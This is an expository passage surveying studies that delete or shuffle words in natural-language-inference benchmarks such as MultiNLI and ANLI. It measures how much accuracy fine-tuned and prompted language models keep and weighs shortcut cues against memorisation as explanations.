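Another way to find out what a model relies on is to remove words that a reader would need and measure how often the model still gives the right label. In *NLI Data Sanity Check*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) deleted one class of words at a time, such as all the nouns, from both sentences of each pair. They argued that if accuracy stayed high on the damaged text, the dataset's labels must be predictable from something other than the meaning of the sentences.

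BERT Base, fine-tuned on ordinary MultiNLI pairs, scored 83.7% on the intact matched development set and 69.8% without nouns. It labelled both of these noun-less pairs correctly:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| To be sure, not all are. | Every single is a. | Contradiction |
| In the other, the beat the. | The are a better. | Neutral |

A person could probably get the first pair right too, because "not all" conflicts with "every single" whatever the missing noun is. The second pair gives a reader almost no basis for choosing a label. So some of the surviving accuracy may come from real inference from the remaining words. Talman and colleagues did not measure how well people do without nouns.

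The evidence about how people respond is better for changes in word order. In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar, 2021), crowd workers called 94% of sentences meaningless when their words had been sorted alphabetically, compared with 8% of ordinary sentences. When the words of MultiNLI hypotheses were sorted the same way, RoBERTa Base kept its original answer on 79% of the pairs, with an average confidence of about 95%.

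Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, shuffled both sentences of each MultiNLI pair 100 times. RoBERTa Large labelled at least one shuffled version correctly for 98.7% of the pairs, but a model guessing at random would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries. A more useful figure is RoBERTa's accuracy on the shuffled versions of pairs it had labelled correctly in normal order, which was about 71%. Two experts scored 58% and 38% on 200 shuffled pairs that Sinha and colleagues had selected because RoBERTa labelled them correctly.

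A fall in accuracy is harder to interpret than a high score. Elazar and colleagues point out that a model may fail on incomplete input because the input looks strange, not because it lacks information, so they swapped premises instead of deleting them. Strangeness may account for some of BERT's drop in accuracy, since fine-tuning on pairs without nouns raised its score on such test pairs from 69.8% to 73.4%. Talman and colleagues interpret this gain as a sign that BERT had learned to rely more on the remaining cues, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

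A pretrained model may also be able to guess some of the missing words. Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022), in *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?*, hid one noun at a time in sentences from a paraphrase corpus. RoBERTa Base guessed the hidden noun correctly 34.1% of the time, and 14.7% when all the other nouns were also missing.

### Measuring how much a model keeps

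Removing nouns lowered BERT's accuracy by 13.9 points on MultiNLI and RoBERTa Large's by 12.0 points on A3, ANLI's third test set. RoBERTa had scored only 44.4% on the intact A3, about 11 points above chance, so a drop similar in size to BERT's left it at roughly chance level.

In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated the experiments with eight large language models and used a measure that allows for this:

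R = 100 · (s_perturbed − c) / (s_clean − c)

Here s_clean is accuracy on the intact pairs, s_perturbed is accuracy on the damaged ones, and c is the accuracy expected by chance, which is 33.3% with three labels. R is the percentage of above-chance accuracy that the model keeps. Their fine-tuned RoBERTa Base scored 87.8% on intact MultiNLI pairs and 72.8% without nouns, so

R = 100 · (72.8 − 33.3) / (87.8 − 33.3) = 100 · 39.5 / 54.5 ≈ 72

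R is less stable when a model's accuracy on intact pairs is close to chance. One of the eight models scored 50.1% on intact A2 pairs, so each point of accuracy it lost there lowered R by six points.

Prompted models also tend to favour a single label when words are removed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of MultiNLI pairs with nouns removed, up from 52% on intact text. Its raw accuracy fell partly because it favoured that label even where its probabilities for the three labels still contained information about the correct one.

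Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this by averaging each label's score over all the pairs with the same kind of damage, then subtracting that average before choosing the highest-scoring label. They call the result centred accuracy. In this invented example, the model prefers neutral on nearly every pair:

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for this pair | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
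| Average over all pairs | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Difference | +0.15 | −0.15 | 0.00 |

The raw answer is neutral, but the model's bias toward neutral is weaker here than usual, so the corrected answer is entailment. The correction uses no gold labels but needs a whole test set to average over. It raises the share of above-chance accuracy that DeepSeek keeps on MultiNLI from 22% to 49%.

### MultiNLI and ANLI compared

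Four of the eight models are open for anyone to download: Qwen3.8 27B, Muse Glimmer 30B and two sizes of OLMo 3, whose pretraining data is also public. The other four run on their providers' servers. The table gives R for each model and for fine-tuned RoBERTa, with the ANLI figures averaged over the three test sets. The RoBERTa, Mistral and Grok figures use raw accuracy, for Mistral and Grok because their scores for each label weren't available.

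| Model | MultiNLI, no nouns | ANLI, no nouns | MultiNLI, no verbs | ANLI, no verbs | MultiNLI, shuffled | ANLI, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 72% | 24% | 81% | 66% | – | – |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% | 79% | 49% | 52% | 2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 14% | 76% | 50% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 63% | 29% | 74% | 60% | 46% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% | 71% | 64% | 46% | 26% |
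| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% | 64% | 58% | 42% | 21% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% | 66% | 56% | 32% | 18% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% | 50% | 47% | – | – |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 43% | 38% | 60% | 68% | – | – |

When nouns are removed, the systems that answer directly keep 36% to 72% of their above-chance accuracy on MultiNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. The 36% is Mistral's and is probably too low, because Mistral's answer bias could not be corrected. All the prompted results come from one prompt template per task, and different wording could change them.

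Model size makes little difference to how much accuracy survives. The two OLMo models were trained on the same data, and the larger one scores about ten points higher on intact ANLI pairs, yet they keep almost the same share of their accuracy on MultiNLI when the nouns are removed (70% and 68%). Showing them five solved examples with the nouns removed worked no better than five intact ones.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute the contrast between MultiNLI and ANLI to the datasets, particularly ANLI's having fewer giveaway cues. Some of the contrast probably arises because deleting nouns harms ANLI more. According to the word counts Talman and colleagues published in 2021, nouns make up about 34% of the deletable words in MultiNLI premises, compared with 52% in A1 and A2 and 41% in A3.

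Deleting verbs gives a fairer comparison of the datasets than deleting nouns, because verbs are a smaller share of ANLI's words than of MultiNLI's. For the systems that answer directly, the gap between the datasets is 3 to 30 points without verbs, compared with 13 to 54 without nouns. There is also a gap when the words are only shuffled, though ANLI's long premises must be harder to put back in order.

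Grok 4.7 is the only one of the eight systems that reasons before answering, and the only one whose shares on the two datasets are close. Reasoning may let a model make more of the remaining words. But Grok answered only 400 pairs per task, so its MultiNLI share has a standard error of roughly six points. Its figures are also uncorrected, and DeepSeek would look like an exception too if judged by its uncorrected MultiNLI share of 22%. I wouldn't conclude much about reasoning models from this one.

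### Whether the models remember the test

MultiNLI has been on the web since 2017, so a language model might recognise a pair even with words removed and recall its label. If so, accuracy should fall less on pairs that were in the pretraining data than on pairs that weren't. If the models use shortcuts instead, the pairs they still label correctly should be those whose remaining words are enough to predict the label.

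RoBERTa's result is evidence against memorization as the main explanation. RoBERTa learned the task from MultiNLI's training pairs, not its test pairs, and it kept more of its accuracy than any of the language models. The results on RTE, a small entailment corpus, are also evidence against memorization. RTE is older than MultiNLI and just as easy to find online, but every language model kept less of its accuracy on RTE than on MultiNLI when nouns were removed. A simple hypothesis-only classifier scored below chance on RTE, so RTE has few word cues that could survive the removal.

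Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also looked for direct signs that Qwen had already seen the datasets. They hid a word in each sentence pair and asked Qwen to supply it, which should be easy for a model that had memorised the text. At first Qwen succeeded on 43% to 70% of the pairs, depending on the dataset, but mostly by copying the word from the other sentence. When the hidden word appeared nowhere else in the pair, Qwen succeeded on 29% of pairs for MultiNLI and 27% to 34% for ANLI.

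They then searched the pretraining data of OLMo 2, the previous version, for runs of 13 tokens from the test pairs. They found 21% of MultiNLI's premises, compared with 72% of A1's and 71% of A2's, presumably because A1 and A2 take their premises from Wikipedia. The source text therefore appeared most often for the datasets on which the models were least robust. Finding long hypotheses would be better evidence that the benchmark itself had leaked, but only 1% to 4% of them turned up.

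Within each dataset, they compared the losses on pairs whose premises they had found against the losses on the rest. Seven of the 80 comparisons showed a clear difference, some in each direction, and about four would be expected by chance. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model can have read a government report without having seen the MultiNLI hypothesis and label that go with one of its sentences, and a search for exact matches misses reformatted copies of a benchmark.

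### Pairs with a giveaway hypothesis

To test the shortcut account, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used their division of MultiNLI into easy pairs, which a simple hypothesis-only classifier labels correctly, and hard ones. Three of the open models lost less on the easy pairs:

| Model | Without nouns | Shuffled | Without the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 7.5 points less | 10.2 points less | 18.1 points less |
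| OLMo 3 7B | 4.0 points less | 6.7 points less | 17.0 points less |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 2.0 points less | Less | Less |

The result in the last column is nearly guaranteed, because it covers only pairs that a classifier can solve without the premise. The noun-less and shuffled results are more informative.

The figures for OLMo 3 32B imply that, without nouns, it kept about 77% of its above-chance accuracy on the easy pairs and about 60% on the hard ones. The 60% figure is three times what it kept on ANLI. Something besides the classifier's cues must be helping on the hard pairs, perhaps subtler cues in the hypothesis, words shared with the premise, or pairs that still make some sense, like "not all are" and "every single is".

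The other models didn't show the pattern reliably on MultiNLI. Mistral and Grok showed no difference, DeepSeek showed one only when the premise was removed, and GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on the easy pairs when the nouns were missing. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis acknowledge that they can't rule out memorisation for the hosted models, whose training data is secret.

### New pairs that no model had seen

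The best way to rule out memorization is to use new text. The 148 cue-free pairs that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5 write from Wikipedia sentences are part of a set of 368. The same models wrote another 168 by following MultiNLI's instructions and examples. Each of the remaining 52 combines a sentence from the first version of an article with one from the current version. All the Wikipedia text dates from after 1 September 2026.

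Fourteen volunteers, none of them native English speakers, labelled the pairs, usually with one volunteer per pair. The researchers kept only the pairs for which every label matched the intended one.

The table gives R for the two groups with generated hypotheses, first without nouns and then with nothing but nouns and verbs.

| Model | No nouns, MultiNLI style | No nouns, cue-free | Only nouns and verbs, MultiNLI style | Only nouns and verbs, cue-free |
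|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 72% | 47% | 49% | 71% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75% | 57% | 50% | 62% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73% | 54% | 59% | 74% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54% | 45% | 50% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 51% | 56% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 49% | 46% | 70% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52% | 37% | 42% | 68% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50% | 42% | – | – |

When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MultiNLI-style pairs, and about as much as on MultiNLI itself. The models can't have memorised these pairs, so memorisation isn't needed to explain their robustness.

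The size of the advantage is less certain. With so few pairs, the difference between the two groups has a standard error of about eight points for each model. Qwen's 25-point gap is clear, but DeepSeek's four-point gap could easily be chance. The agreement among all eight models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same pairs. The cue-free hypotheses are also longer, so cues may not account for the whole gap.

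When only nouns and verbs were left, the order reversed, and all seven models tested kept more accuracy on the cue-free pairs. Three open models had shown an advantage on easy MultiNLI pairs, and the same treatment had removed it. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis explain that this treatment deletes the function words that carry MultiNLI's strongest cues, including "not" and "no".

Negation seems important here. Standard taggers class "not" and "never" as adverbs, and keeping adverbs along with nouns and verbs raised OLMo 3 32B's share on MultiNLI from 38% to 59%, but on ANLI only from 8% to 9%.

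But the reversal doesn't show that the models were using negation as a shortcut, because "not" is also part of what a sentence means. If the premise is that a museum opened in May and the hypothesis is that it did not open in May, deleting the "not" makes the hypothesis seem to follow, so even a perfect reasoner would get the pair wrong. About 39% of the contradictions in the MultiNLI-style group contain a negation word and none in the cue-free group do, so one would expect a reversal whether or not the models used the shortcut. The advantage when nouns are removed is better evidence for shortcuts.

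Even so, the same eight models scored 93% to 98% on the cue-free pairs when the text was intact. A model can therefore benefit from cues in damaged text and still be able to infer, at least on pairs as easy as these.

### Answers a model already knows

A model can also keep its accuracy because it learned the answer in training. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested this with 1,519 yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark that pairs each question with passages from the research literature. They damaged the passages and left the questions intact. A classifier trained on the questions alone did no better than always answering "yes", so the wording of the questions gives away little about the answers.

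Without the passages, five models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance, measured by how well they ranked the "yes" questions above the "no" questions. On MultiNLI without premises, the same models kept 26% to 51%. The models showed no sign of having memorised the benchmark, so they were probably relying on medical knowledge. Reducing the passages to nouns and verbs lowered performance little more than deleting the nouns did, whereas on MultiNLI it lowered performance far more.
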